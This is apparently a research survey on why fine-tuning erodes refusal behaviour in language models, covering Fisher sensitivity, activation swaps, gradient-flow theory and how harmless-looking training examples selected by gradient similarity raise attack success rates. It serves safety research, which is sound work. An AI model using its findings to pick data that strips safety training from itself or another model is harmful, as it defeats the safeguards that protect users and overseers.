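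The angles Yang and colleagues measured are weak support for their view that harmful updates are special. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Between the alignment direction and harmful updates it averaged 0.0006, against 0.0085 for random directions. Both figures are close to zero, as expected in a space with billions of dimensions, where almost every direction, including those of harmless learning, is nearly at right angles to any given one. The difference in width is better evidence, although it comes from harmful training data.

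### Measuring sensitivity with Fisher information

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change of the weights in a given direction changes the model's outputs. To compute it, researchers take the gradient *s* of the log-probability of an answer and average the products *s sᵀ* over many prompts and answers. The result is a matrix *F*. For a small shift Δ of the weights, the change in the model's output probabilities (measured by a quantity called the KL divergence) is approximately

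½ Δᵀ *F* Δ.

In a hypothetical model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, that affect its outputs independently, moving either weight changes the outputs by half that weight's Fisher information times the square of the distance moved.

| Behaviour | Fisher along *a* | Fisher along *b* | Share of *a* | Change if *a* moves 0.1 | Change if *b* moves 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 100 | 1 | 99% | 0.5 | 0.005 |
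| Maths answers | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Changing *b* by 0.1 hardly affects either behaviour. Changing *a* by the same amount affects refusals a lot and maths a little, so someone who tested only maths would think the update was harmless.

In the table, sharpness is the largest Fisher value (100 for refusals, 6 for maths), and concentration is the most sensitive direction's share of the total (99% for refusals, 60% for maths). A behaviour can be concentrated without being fragile. If both refusal values were 10,000 times smaller, *a* would still have 99% of the total, but changing it would barely affect refusals.

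Sharpness also limits how far a model can safely move. If the model starts where its safety loss is flat, and that loss can rise by *m* before refusals fail, then *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) gives a safe distance of

δ = √(2*m*/λ),

where λ is the sharpest curvature, for which Fisher information can stand in. With *m* = 0.02, the invented model can move 0.2 along *b* but only 0.02 along *a*. The formula guarantees safety within that distance but doesn't say that refusals fail immediately beyond it.

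Guo and colleagues measured both properties in real models, one block of weights at a time. They used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 100 questions from SciQ, a science exam dataset. In the starting model, the top direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27.1% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also reports that a few directions dominate the Fisher information for safety.

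Further alignment training on about 10,000 refusals reduced the model's sharpness for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers, which is consistent with the flat bottom of a basin. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the sharpness for refusals 11.2-fold in one group of weights in the final layer. The same fine-tuning raised it only 1.2-fold in a model trained on science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the last stage of refusing fragile again.

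But they measured the increase after the refusals had already weakened, so it could be a result of the weakening rather than its cause. They calculated sharpness from gradients on refusal answers, and those gradients grow when the model becomes less sure of refusing. For a simple yes-or-no choice, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of refusing. It grows a hundredfold when *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.9, so an 11.2-fold rise would need only a modest loss of confidence. However, less confidence alone should have made every layer sharper, and the middle layers became flatter. Something specific to the final layers therefore seems to have changed.

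### Erased or overridden?

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning stops a model from acting on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, rather than destroying its ability to tell them apart. On their account, pretraining gives a model its knowledge of harmful subjects, and alignment mainly teaches it to refuse requests about them.

Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing an aligned model with the same model after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer alters a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it on. An output step then turns the last list into a score for every possible next word. The researchers applied this output step after each layer and subtracted the highest score for a compliant opening word from the highest score for a refusing one to get a refusal margin. If the margin is positive, the model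 is heading for a refusal.

In the aligned model, the margin became positive in the late layers. Something in the fine-tuned model still favoured refusing, since the refusal score still rose through the layers. But the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive.

To find where the outcome was decided, they swapped activations between the models:

1. They gave both models the same harmful prompt and saved the aligned model's activation after one layer, at the point where the reply begins.
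2. They put that activation into the fine-tuned model in place of its own, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
3. They measured how much of the difference between the two models' margins this removed.

Suppose the aligned model's margin is +4 and the fine-tuned model's is −2. A swap that raises the fine-tuned model's margin to +1 recovers half of the 6-point difference. In the real test, swaps in later layers recovered more, and a swap in the final layer recovered 96.9%. The reverse swap, from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one, turned a positive margin negative.

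The 96.9% figure is less informative than it seems because only the output step comes after the final layer. Replacing that layer's activation therefore nearly replaces the fine-tuned model's answer with the aligned model's. The same swap would probably transfer any behaviour, such as naming the capital of France. The weaker effect of earlier swaps is more informative. Even when the fine-tuned model received an activation from the aligned model halfway through, its later layers still tended to produce compliance.

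Recovery was also quick. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. The test prompts cover 11 kinds of harm. If fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognise them, ten examples would hardly be enough to reteach them all, but they could be enough to reconnect an existing ability to refusals.

Guo and colleagues restored some refusals without any training by starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". For a Llama model whose alignment training included 10,000 refusals, this cut the ASR after fine-tuning from 59.6% to 2.1%. For one whose training included 256, the ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. This is weaker evidence, because a reply that begins with an apology will often continue as a refusal whatever the request.

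Refusals may also recover quickly because refusing is easy to learn. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) restored refusals with a single safety example, and found that different safety examples push the weights in almost the same direction. A model that learned to refuse everything would also have an ASR of 0%. After recovery, Guo and colleagues tested the models mainly on multiple-choice and yes-or-no knowledge questions, which may not reveal over-refusal. Most scores barely changed, but two models lost 11 and 13 points on BoolQ. Testing the repaired models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would show whether they could still tell the difference. Giving the same ten examples to a model that had never learned to refuse would be a useful control.

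Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of measurement in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three models on Dolly and compared each model's loss on individual texts before and after. The before and after losses had correlations between 0.85 and 0.995 for harmful texts, and between −0.47 and 0.86 for other kinds of text, such as code and medical questions. The shape of the loss surface around Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed by 1.5% for harmful texts and 20.4% for Alpaca texts. They infer that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to a less influential part of the weights rather than erasing it.

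But this loss measures how well a model predicts a harmful text, not whether it refuses a request. If the losses on three texts fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1, even if the model no longer refuses requests for any of them. The result suggests that fine-tuning on Dolly leaves the order of harmful texts by loss much the same, which is equally compatible with refusals having been overridden or erased.

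### Does safety have its own place in the weights?

If refusals depended on a separate set of weights, a developer could protect those weights and train the rest. The evidence that such a set exists is mixed.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training, using prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In each layer, attention weights move information between words, and MLP weights process each word's activation separately. In a Qwen-based pair, copying all the MLP weights restored 27 of 30 refusals on AdvBench, while copying all the attention weights restored 10. When they added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, the most useful first block was layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) in both pairs of models and on all three tests.

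Those layers are well before the end. Copying the last five layers in full restored 7 of 30 refusals on AdvBench in the Qwen-based pair and none in a Llama pair. This doesn't necessarily contradict the final-layer result of Guo and colleagues, because the experiments test different things. Refusals may depend on the middle layers, and fine-tuning may interfere with a later step.

The copied weights did not behave like a self-contained safety component. In five of six searches, adding another block from the safety-trained model sometimes reduced refusals. Copying all the MLP weights in the Qwen-based pair also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

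Attempts to find a fixed safety region have also given inconsistent answers, and a region that moves when the test prompts change is hard to protect. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried four search methods with ten safety datasets. The regions they found had low to moderate overlap, and overlapped even less after the team refined them using harmless requests.

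Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) make the most direct challenge in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version, and ranked directions by how much alignment had changed the weights along them. They then fine-tuned five aligned models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples. The top alignment directions accounted for about the same share of the weight updates in both cases, whereas their share should have been larger for the harmful examples if those directions were specific to safety.

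Those directions strongly affected learning in general, not just safety. Keeping only the part of an update along them preserved more of both the maths improvement and the harm than keeping a random part of the same size. The difference was sometimes small. In one comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness was 3.66 on a five-point scale, against about 3.55 for random directions. When the team trained on maths with 20% harmful examples and then removed the top alignment directions from the update, harmfulness and maths accuracy both fell.

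*LoX* (2025) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting the largest changes made in alignment. The two positions are partly compatible, because refusals can depend on a few directions that other abilities also use. In the invented two-weight model, nearly all of the sensitivity of refusals lies along *a*, and so does more than half of the sensitivity of maths. Guo and colleagues provide evidence of concentration. Ponkshe and colleagues provide evidence of sharing, though their tests rule out only a separation by fixed directions, and safety might be separable in some more complicated way. Still, freezing the directions that matter most for refusals would probably slow learning too.

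### The same basin under four explanations

A narrow basin explains why step size matters. If refusals in the two-weight model fail once *a* has moved by 0.02, a noisy step of 0.05 along *a* breaks them, but steps of 0.001 that mostly cancel out do not. However, the basin would have the same shape whichever explanation of safety loss is correct.

Suppose the original model starts at *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, loses its refusals once *a* passes 0.02, and would do a new task well at *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. It can then learn the task and keep its refusals, so if large steps push *a* past 0.02, the optimisation is at fault. If the loss surface bends the route through *a* = 0.03, even tiny steps will take the model past the limit, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* predicts. If only some training examples push *a* away from 0, leaving them out may solve the problem. If all weights that do the task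 well have *a* above 0.02, no training method can keep both the skill and the refusals.

In all four cases, testing models with weights close to the original's would show safety dropping sharply at *a* = 0.02. These tests wouldn't show where the good solutions to the new task lie, or which paths lead to them.

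## Would refusals still erode if every step were tiny?

Gradient flow is the path that training would follow if every step were infinitely small and used the whole dataset. Theorists use it to separate the route that fine-tuning takes through the weights from the effects of step size and noise. If refusals erode along that path too, unstable optimisation can't be the only cause.

### Training without steps

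Gradient flow obeys the equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss on the new task and ∇L for its gradient. The variable *t* is called training time, though it has nothing to do with hours on a clock.

*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) describes ordinary gradient descent as solving this equation numerically in short, straight steps. After *n* steps at a learning rate of η, gradient descent has reached roughly *t* = η*n*. A run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a run of 10,000 steps at 0.0001 both reach *t* = 1, but the second stays closer to the smooth curve.

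Smaller steps also reduce the noise from training on small batches. According to *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), small-batch training follows gradient flow on the loss for the full dataset as the learning rate goes to zero. With smaller steps, training uses more batches in the same amount of training time, and their errors partly cancel. With a learning rate 100 times lower, noise would push the weights only about a tenth as far off course over the same *t*.

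### How a smooth path can reach unsafe weights

Springer and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that refusals can erode even along this ideal path. The two-weight model from the previous section, whose refusals fail once *a* passes 0.02, shows how. Suppose its output on the new task is *b*(1 + *a*) and the correct output is 1, so the loss is ½(1 − *b*(1 + *a*))². Training starts with both weights at zero. Setting *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 would solve the task perfectly and keep the refusals.

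At the start, changing *a* alone does nothing to the output, because it is multiplied by *b*, which is zero. The first gradient therefore moves only *b*. By the time *b* reaches 0.1, raising *a* also brings the output closer to 1, so the gradient pushes *a* up too. Gradient flow takes *a* past 0.02 when *b* is about 0.2, with only a fifth of the task learned. It ends at roughly *a* = 0.27 and *b* = 0.79, where the model does the task perfectly and has lost its refusals.

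Smaller steps would not help here, but a single huge step, with a learning rate of 1, would have landed exactly on the safe solution. That result depends on the particular numbers used, but it shows that more stable training is not necessarily safer.

For a real model, Springer and colleagues approximate the early part of the path as

θ(*t*) − θ* = −*t* *g* + (*t*²/2) ∇*g* *g* + O(*t*³).

Here θ* is the aligned model's weights, *g* is the first gradient of the new task's loss, and ∇*g* is a matrix describing how the gradient changes as the weights move. O(*t*³) is an error of at most a constant times *t*³. The formula resembles the one for how far a car travels, which adds the distance due to its starting speed to the distance due to its acceleration. In the invented model, the starting speed along *a* is zero and the acceleration is 1, so *a* grows at first as *t*²/2.

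Their Alignment Instability Condition holds when three things are true of the aligned model and the new task:

- Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all the Fisher information for refusals, which measures how strongly moving the weights changes them, lies in a few directions.
- Initial orthogonality: the first gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- Curvature coupling: the acceleration ∇*g* *g* does have a component in them, of at least some size γ once each direction is weighted by its sensitivity.

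Under this condition, the weights drift into the sensitive directions in proportion to *t*². Damage to refusals is proportional to the square of that drift, as in the Fisher formula, so it grows as *t*⁴.

The table compares this with a task whose first gradient already points along *a* and moves the weights at a speed of 0.1. The Fisher information along *a* is still 100, so the damage is 50*a*². The figures include only the leading term of each path.

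| Training time *t* | *a*, curved path | Damage | *a*, direct path | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00125 | 0.00008 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16 on the curved path and by 4 on the direct one. The curved path looks safer for most of the run, and a developer who checked refusals at *t* = 0.05 would find almost nothing wrong. Springer and colleagues think this explains why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. The steep edge of the safety basin would also make a gradual drift look sudden on either path.

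### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested for low-rank sensitivity in two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and used random projection to compress the gradients for each block of weights to 4,096 numbers. They then built a Fisher matrix for each block from the compressed gradients. In every type of block, a few directions had far more Fisher information than the rest.

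Part of that result was inevitable. A matrix averaged from 100 gradients can have Fisher information in at most 100 directions, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 had to show none. The sharp decline within those 100 is the informative part. Springer and colleagues did not run the same test on an unrelated ability, but Guo and colleagues' comparison with science questions suggests that refusals are more concentrated.

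They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, either training all the weights or using LoRA. The datasets included SamSum (dialogues to summarise), GSM8K (school maths problems) and Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary-looking examples that an earlier team had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. They gave each fine-tuned model an overlap score, Δᵀ*F*Δ, where Δ is the compressed change in the weights and *F* is the Fisher matrix for safe answers. A high score means the weights moved a long way in directions that matter for safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' replies to AdvBench from 1 (harmless) to 5.

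| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
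| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trainable, the two sets of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the benign sets scored much lower. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, which did about as much harm as the bad advice but did not score clearly higher than the benign sets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection was too noisy or that Alpaca is too varied.

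That exception matters because the theory is meant to explain how harmless-looking data can break refusals. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so the score worked best on data that a reader would already have found suspicious. Fine-tuning Qwen on maths problems raised its harmfulness grade to 3.42, close to the 3.78 for risky financial advice, yet the maths problems belonged to the benign group, which the score rated low.

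With LoRA, the score no longer tracked harmfulness clearly. One explanation Springer and colleagues offer is that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so a Fisher matrix computed before training becomes a poor guide.

They present the score as a way to assess risk before anyone tests the model's behaviour. But it requires a finished fine-tuning run, since Δ is the change that the run produced. A high score also doesn't show how the weights got there, because a curved path, a direct one or a few oversized steps could all end in the same place.

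The training settings make the cause harder to identify. The runs used only four examples per step, with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LLaMA and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwen. In the sweep by Qi and colleagues, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ roughly doubled the harm. An advocate of the instability explanation would expect these settings to weaken refusals with or without curvature coupling.

### Is the erosion inevitable?

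Springer and colleagues call alignment degradation unavoidable and an intrinsic property of gradient descent on curved surfaces, but their theorem covers only models and tasks that satisfy the condition. They did not measure curvature coupling in either model. Two of their runs also showed no erosion, since with LoRA, LLaMA's grade was 1.10 after fine-tuning on either SamSum or GSM8K, compared with 1.11 before.

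They say that calculating the coupling still takes too much computation. A rough estimate may be feasible, because ∇*g* *g* is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction. Researchers could compare the gradient at two nearby points without writing out the full matrix ∇*g*. They would still have to work out how much of the difference lies in the safety-sensitive directions.

The theorem is also local, so it describes the path only for some unspecified short time after the start. That time could be five steps or a whole epoch, and the damage within it may be too small to break refusals. Later the path may turn away again.

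The published proof of the fourth-power law has a gap even for short times. Its lower limit on the damage allows for an error that grows as *t*³, which can exceed the *t*⁴ term early in training. At *t* = 0.1, for example, *t*³ is 0.001 and *t*⁴ is 0.0001. The invented model avoids this problem because its damage depends only on *a*², but a real model would need a similar extra assumption. An appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, and in that case the law holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

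This doesn't show that every model good at the new task is unsafe. In the invented example, gradient flow misses a perfect solution that keeps the refusals, but a training method that held *a* at zero throughout would find it. Springer and colleagues warn that blocking the sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. But if the program removes those directions from every gradient, the path can't bend into them, so the remaining danger is that other directions become sensitive later. The theorem is therefore a reason to change the training method, but it provides little information about where the Pareto frontier lies.

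### Does the path start out safe?

The fourth-power law also requires the first gradient to avoid the sensitive directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* allows for tasks where the gradient doesn't avoid them and the damage starts immediately, growing as *t*². Some evidence suggests that this simpler case is common.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards behaviour from its earlier, larger phases of training. The researchers defined a "reversion direction" in the model's activations and measured how closely the changes during fine-tuning aligned with it. The cosine similarity was already 0.43 after the first update and rose to 0.65 by step 20. When they blocked movement along that direction, harmfulness was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss in task performance.

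A cosine of 0.43 after one update is a lot of overlap for a path that is supposed to start out safe. The later rise is consistent with a path that turns further towards unsafe behaviour. But the experiment measures a direction in the activations, while Springer and colleagues define initial orthogonality using directions in the weights, so it doesn't test their definition.

Ponkshe and colleagues found evidence against the fine-tuning path curving strongly towards safety-sensitive directions. They measured how much of the total weight update from fine-tuning on maths lay along the directions that alignment had changed most, and found no more than along equally large random sets of directions. If the path had curved steadily towards the alignment directions, more of the update should have lain along them than along the random ones. However, they identified these directions from changes in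 the weights, and they may not be the ones with the most Fisher information. Even a small component could also do great damage if refusals are sensitive enough to it.

Tiny steps can change other behaviour even when a model's output is linear in its weights. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove this in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* for gradient descent on a few examples with a squared-error loss. For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its output for an input (*x*, *y*) is *x* times the first weight plus *y* times the second. Using gradient descent to raise its output for (1, 0) by 1 raises the first weight by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. This also raises the output for the untrained input (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6. Any sufficiently small learning rate gives the same result.

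Lowering the second weight by 0.75 would have cancelled that side effect without changing the trained answer. Gradient descent doesn't make this change because it would not reduce the loss. In their general theorem, the side effect has a minimum size that depends on how strongly the directions used in fine-tuning also affect the other inputs. Keeping the weights close to their starting point does not remove the side effect.

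The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear and simple non-linear models, not on chatbots. It also covers any change in the outputs, so the change for a harmful request could be a slightly reworded refusal. Still, it describes a way to lose refusals that doesn't depend on noisy steps or a curved path.

### Slower steps, same path

These accounts and the instability explanation predict different results when the steps are made smaller. For plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by ten and taking ten times as many steps leaves *t* unchanged. If the path itself causes the loss of refusals, the model should reach nearly the same weights and lose nearly as many refusals, whereas most refusals should survive if the cause is oversized or noisy steps.

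The result could also be mixed. Suppose the ASR is 30% after 400 steps at 0.01, but levels off at 12% as the steps get smaller and more numerous. Step size and noise would then account for 18 points. The other 12 could come from a curved path, direct overlap, or a task with no safe solution. Researchers could distinguish the first two by measuring how much early damage grows when *t* doubles, which would be 16-fold for a curved path and fourfold for direct overlap. They would need to measure damage by the change in the model's output probabilities, because the ASR barely moves until refusals fail.

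Curvature can also do harm that is distinct from the bending of the path and shrinks with the step size. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, which the researchers fine-tuned and then trained again on pretraining data. They split each step's effect on the fine-tuned behaviour into a part proportional to the learning rate and a curvature part proportional to its square. The curvature part mattered more when less pretraining data had been mixed into the fine-tuning data, and it could erase the behaviour even without gradient conflict. With half the learning rate and twice as many steps, the total curvature part would be about half as large, and in gradient flow it disappears. This result therefore fits the instability explanation better than the one by Springer and colleagues.

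*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* gives some support for a shared path. It found that, under fixed training conditions, runs on a narrow task followed a common curve of task loss against broader abilities. Many methods meant to stabilise training mainly changed how fast a model moved along this curve. But redirecting the updates towards directions of lower curvature took models off the curve and kept more of their broader abilities at the same training performance. The paper measured general abilities, and refusals may behave differently.

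Other results don't fit a path-only explanation. In Qi and colleagues' sweep, a run with a low learning rate did less harm than one with a higher rate, despite about three times as much training time. Kim and colleagues found that extra epochs at a low learning rate reduced the attack success rate, but a steadily growing drift should have raised it. Both results suggest that step size matters in ordinary runs, though neither contradicts a theorem about the first moments of training.

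Both teams used AdamW, which is based on Adam. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a different small-step limit for Adam. With full batches and fixed momentum settings, all weights change at nearly the same speed, and the gradient determines little more than whether each one increases or decreases. So *t*, the learning rate times the number of steps, still measures progress along a path, but that path is not gradient flow.

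This could make a curved path more dangerous. In the invented model, *a* would rise at full speed as soon as its gradient was even slightly nonzero. It would reach 0.02 at about *t* = 0.02, roughly ten times sooner than under gradient flow, and doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by 4 instead of 16. Small gradients in safety-sensitive weights, which are considered harmless under initial orthogonality, would no longer mean small movements.

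Batch size can also change the path, however small the steps. Adam divides the average gradient by the typical size (root mean square) of recent gradients, which includes their noise. Take four examples with gradients of +3, +1, −2 and +2. Processed as one batch, they always give a gradient of 1, so the weight moves at full speed. Processed one at a time, they still average 1, but their typical size is about 2.1, so the weight moves at a little under half speed. Weights with noisier gradients slow down more, which changes the direction of the path as well as the speed. With AdamW, comparing runs with the same learning rate times steps is therefore fair only if they also use the same batch size.

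## How much depends on the fine-tuning data?

Training settings can't explain one of Kim and colleagues' results. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on two subsets of Orca, a Microsoft Research collection of more than 500,000 instructions with answers. The subsets covered all 15 of Orca's task types and were about as large as Dolly and Alpaca, yet the model kept almost all of its refusals.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | ASR | MT-Bench | Similarity to safety data |
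|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 | 0.002 |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 | 0.005 |
| Orca, smaller subset | 15,000 | 0.0% | 4.83 | 0.013 |
| Orca, larger subset | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 | 0.013 |

An ASR of 0.19% means that one of the 520 AdvBench prompts succeeded. Each Orca model also scored at least as high on MT-Bench as the model trained on a similar number of Dolly or Alpaca examples.

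The last column uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, to compare each dataset with a public set of safety examples. Orca's score is the highest but still only 0.013, so although resembling safety examples might help protect refusals, Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity alone explains the gap. The scores may not mean much, because researchers normally use CKA to compare two descriptions of the same examples, such as the activations of two layers on the same prompts. Dolly and a safety dataset have no examples in common, and pairing their examples arbitrarily could give a score near zero however similar the datasets were.

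Two simpler explanations are possible. Orca may contain refusals, because GPT-4, an aligned model, wrote many of its answers, and Kim and colleagues don't mention removing refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues removed them from Alpaca and Dolly. Even a few refusals among 15,000 examples could matter a lot, since Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to repair a model. Orca's answers may also be close to what Llama would have written, which would leave Llama little to learn. Counting the refusals in the subsets would test the first explanation, and measuring Llama's loss on Orca before training would test the second.

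### Harmless examples that act like harmful ones

The best-known account of why datasets differ is gradient conflict. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, start from an approximation for what one small training step on an example *z* does to the loss on some other example *z′*:

loss on *z′* before − loss on *z′* after ≈ η *g*(*z*) · *g*(*z′*),

where η is the learning rate and *g* the gradient. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products.

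Suppose the loss on *z′*, a harmful request with a compliant answer, has a gradient of (1, 2) on two weights. A harmless training example with a gradient of (3, 1) gives a dot product of 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step on this example lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.05, so the model becomes more likely to comply. A second harmless example, with a gradient of (3, −2), gives a dot product of −1, so a step on it makes the harmful answer slightly less likely, though someone reading the two examples couldn't tell which has which effect.

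He et al. found that the choice of harmless examples made a large difference to safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time and averaged the results over five runs. With random examples from Alpaca, the attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 0% to 13.0%. With Alpaca examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful data, it rose to 66.5%, about the same as with 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). With examples from Dolly, the rate was 8.2% for random examples and 53.3% for the selected ones.

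Maths problems were common among the damaging examples, and 100 random problems from GSM8K raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 41.0%. But the subject may matter less than the format. Changing only the format of the answers in a random Alpaca set raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. The team suggests that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, so training that changes how replies begin can displace the opening "I'm sorry".

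Their measurements also pose a problem for the theory. The gradients of random Alpaca examples had an average cosine similarity of about −0.04 with those of harmful data, so they pointed slightly away from the harmful gradients. According to the approximation, training on these examples should have made harmful answers a little less likely, yet the ASR rose. The approximation covers only a single step of plain gradient descent from the original weights, so it may not hold over a run of 25 steps.

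In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmless but unusual Alpaca examples led to an average harmfulness grade of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 1.13 for random examples. Training on very short answers also weakened refusals, but it made the model less useful.

This is weaker evidence for conflict than it looks, because Guan and colleagues identified outliers mainly by the size of each example's gradient, without comparing these gradients with those of harmful answers or refusals. Examples with large gradients tend to cause large updates, so the result could equally support the instability explanation. An optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales the steps, would reduce this effect but might not remove it.

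### Do low-conflict examples preserve refusals?

If conflict were the main cause, fine-tuning on examples with little conflict should do little harm to safety. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training. They fine-tuned each model on three sets of Alpaca examples: 100 chosen at random, the 100 with the lowest similarity to harmful gradients, and the 100 that Guan's method ranked lowest.

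| Starting model | Random | Least similar to harmful data | Lowest by Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.20% | 52.70% | 66.67% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.00% | 54.20% | 61.82% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.40% | 54.55% | 70.61% |

Choosing the examples least similar to harmful data lowered the ASR by 9 to 29 percentage points, but never below 52%. Guan's ranking lowered it for two of the models and raised it for the third. That increase may be due to chance, because Guo and colleagues averaged only two runs and elsewhere report 59.6% instead of 63.4% for the third model after 100 Alpaca examples. The smallest improvement, from 63.40% to 54.55%, is uncertain for the same reason.

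Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how bad the damage is but isn't needed for refusals to collapse. Their test doesn't settle this, because neither ranking directly measures conflict with refusals. The first compares examples only with harmful data, which He and colleagues had already found to be an unreliable way to rank them. In their tests, the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data produced an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the most similar ones. When they also took similarity to refusals into account, the lowest-ranked 100 produced only 3.8%.

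So Guo's "least conflicting" examples may have conflicted with refusals quite strongly. Repeating the test with the two-sided ranking would be fairer, though that ranking also has failures. In He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked Dolly examples led to an attack success rate of 17.5%, about twice the rate for random examples.

The training settings may also have hidden part of the data's effect. Guo's learning rate was high enough to damage general knowledge too, and even ideal examples might do harm at that rate.

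Conflict helps explain why one set of harmless examples can do several times as much damage as another under identical settings. It doesn't yet explain why random examples, whose gradients point slightly away from harm, weaken refusals at all.

### Following the drift, example by example

A gradient taken before training may poorly predict what happens later in the run. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the weights throughout training. They defined a "danger direction" as the change in weights caused by fine-tuning on unsafe answers, and a "safety direction" as the change caused by further alignment training.

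Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples moved its weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety one. A judge model's safety score for the replies fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. The score was still about 4.0 when the weights had moved 6.0 units along the danger direction, and most of the fall came after that, even though the drift was slowing. A model nearing the edge of a safety basin would behave this way. Two Llama models drifted in the same way, as did all three models when trained on Alpaca.

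These runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the drift doesn't require large steps, although it had ten epochs to accumulate. The meaning of the danger direction is less certain. Wang and colleagues produced it by ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, as in the benign runs, but used a different method for the safety direction. Some of the movement shared by the benign runs and the danger direction may therefore come from the method and have nothing to do with harm. A third direction, made by fine-tuning on other harmless data, would have shown how much.

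They then scored each training example's risk by whether learning it would push the weights more towards danger than towards safety. They formed five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. This table shows the ASR for the highest- and lowest-risk groups, using one of their two danger directions.

| Model | Dolly, highest risk | Dolly, lowest risk | Alpaca, highest risk | Alpaca, lowest risk |
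|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.27% | 2.55% | 50.91% | 3.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.82% | 4.73% | 65.82% | 0.36% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 45.27% | 0.36% | 30.00% | 0.18% |

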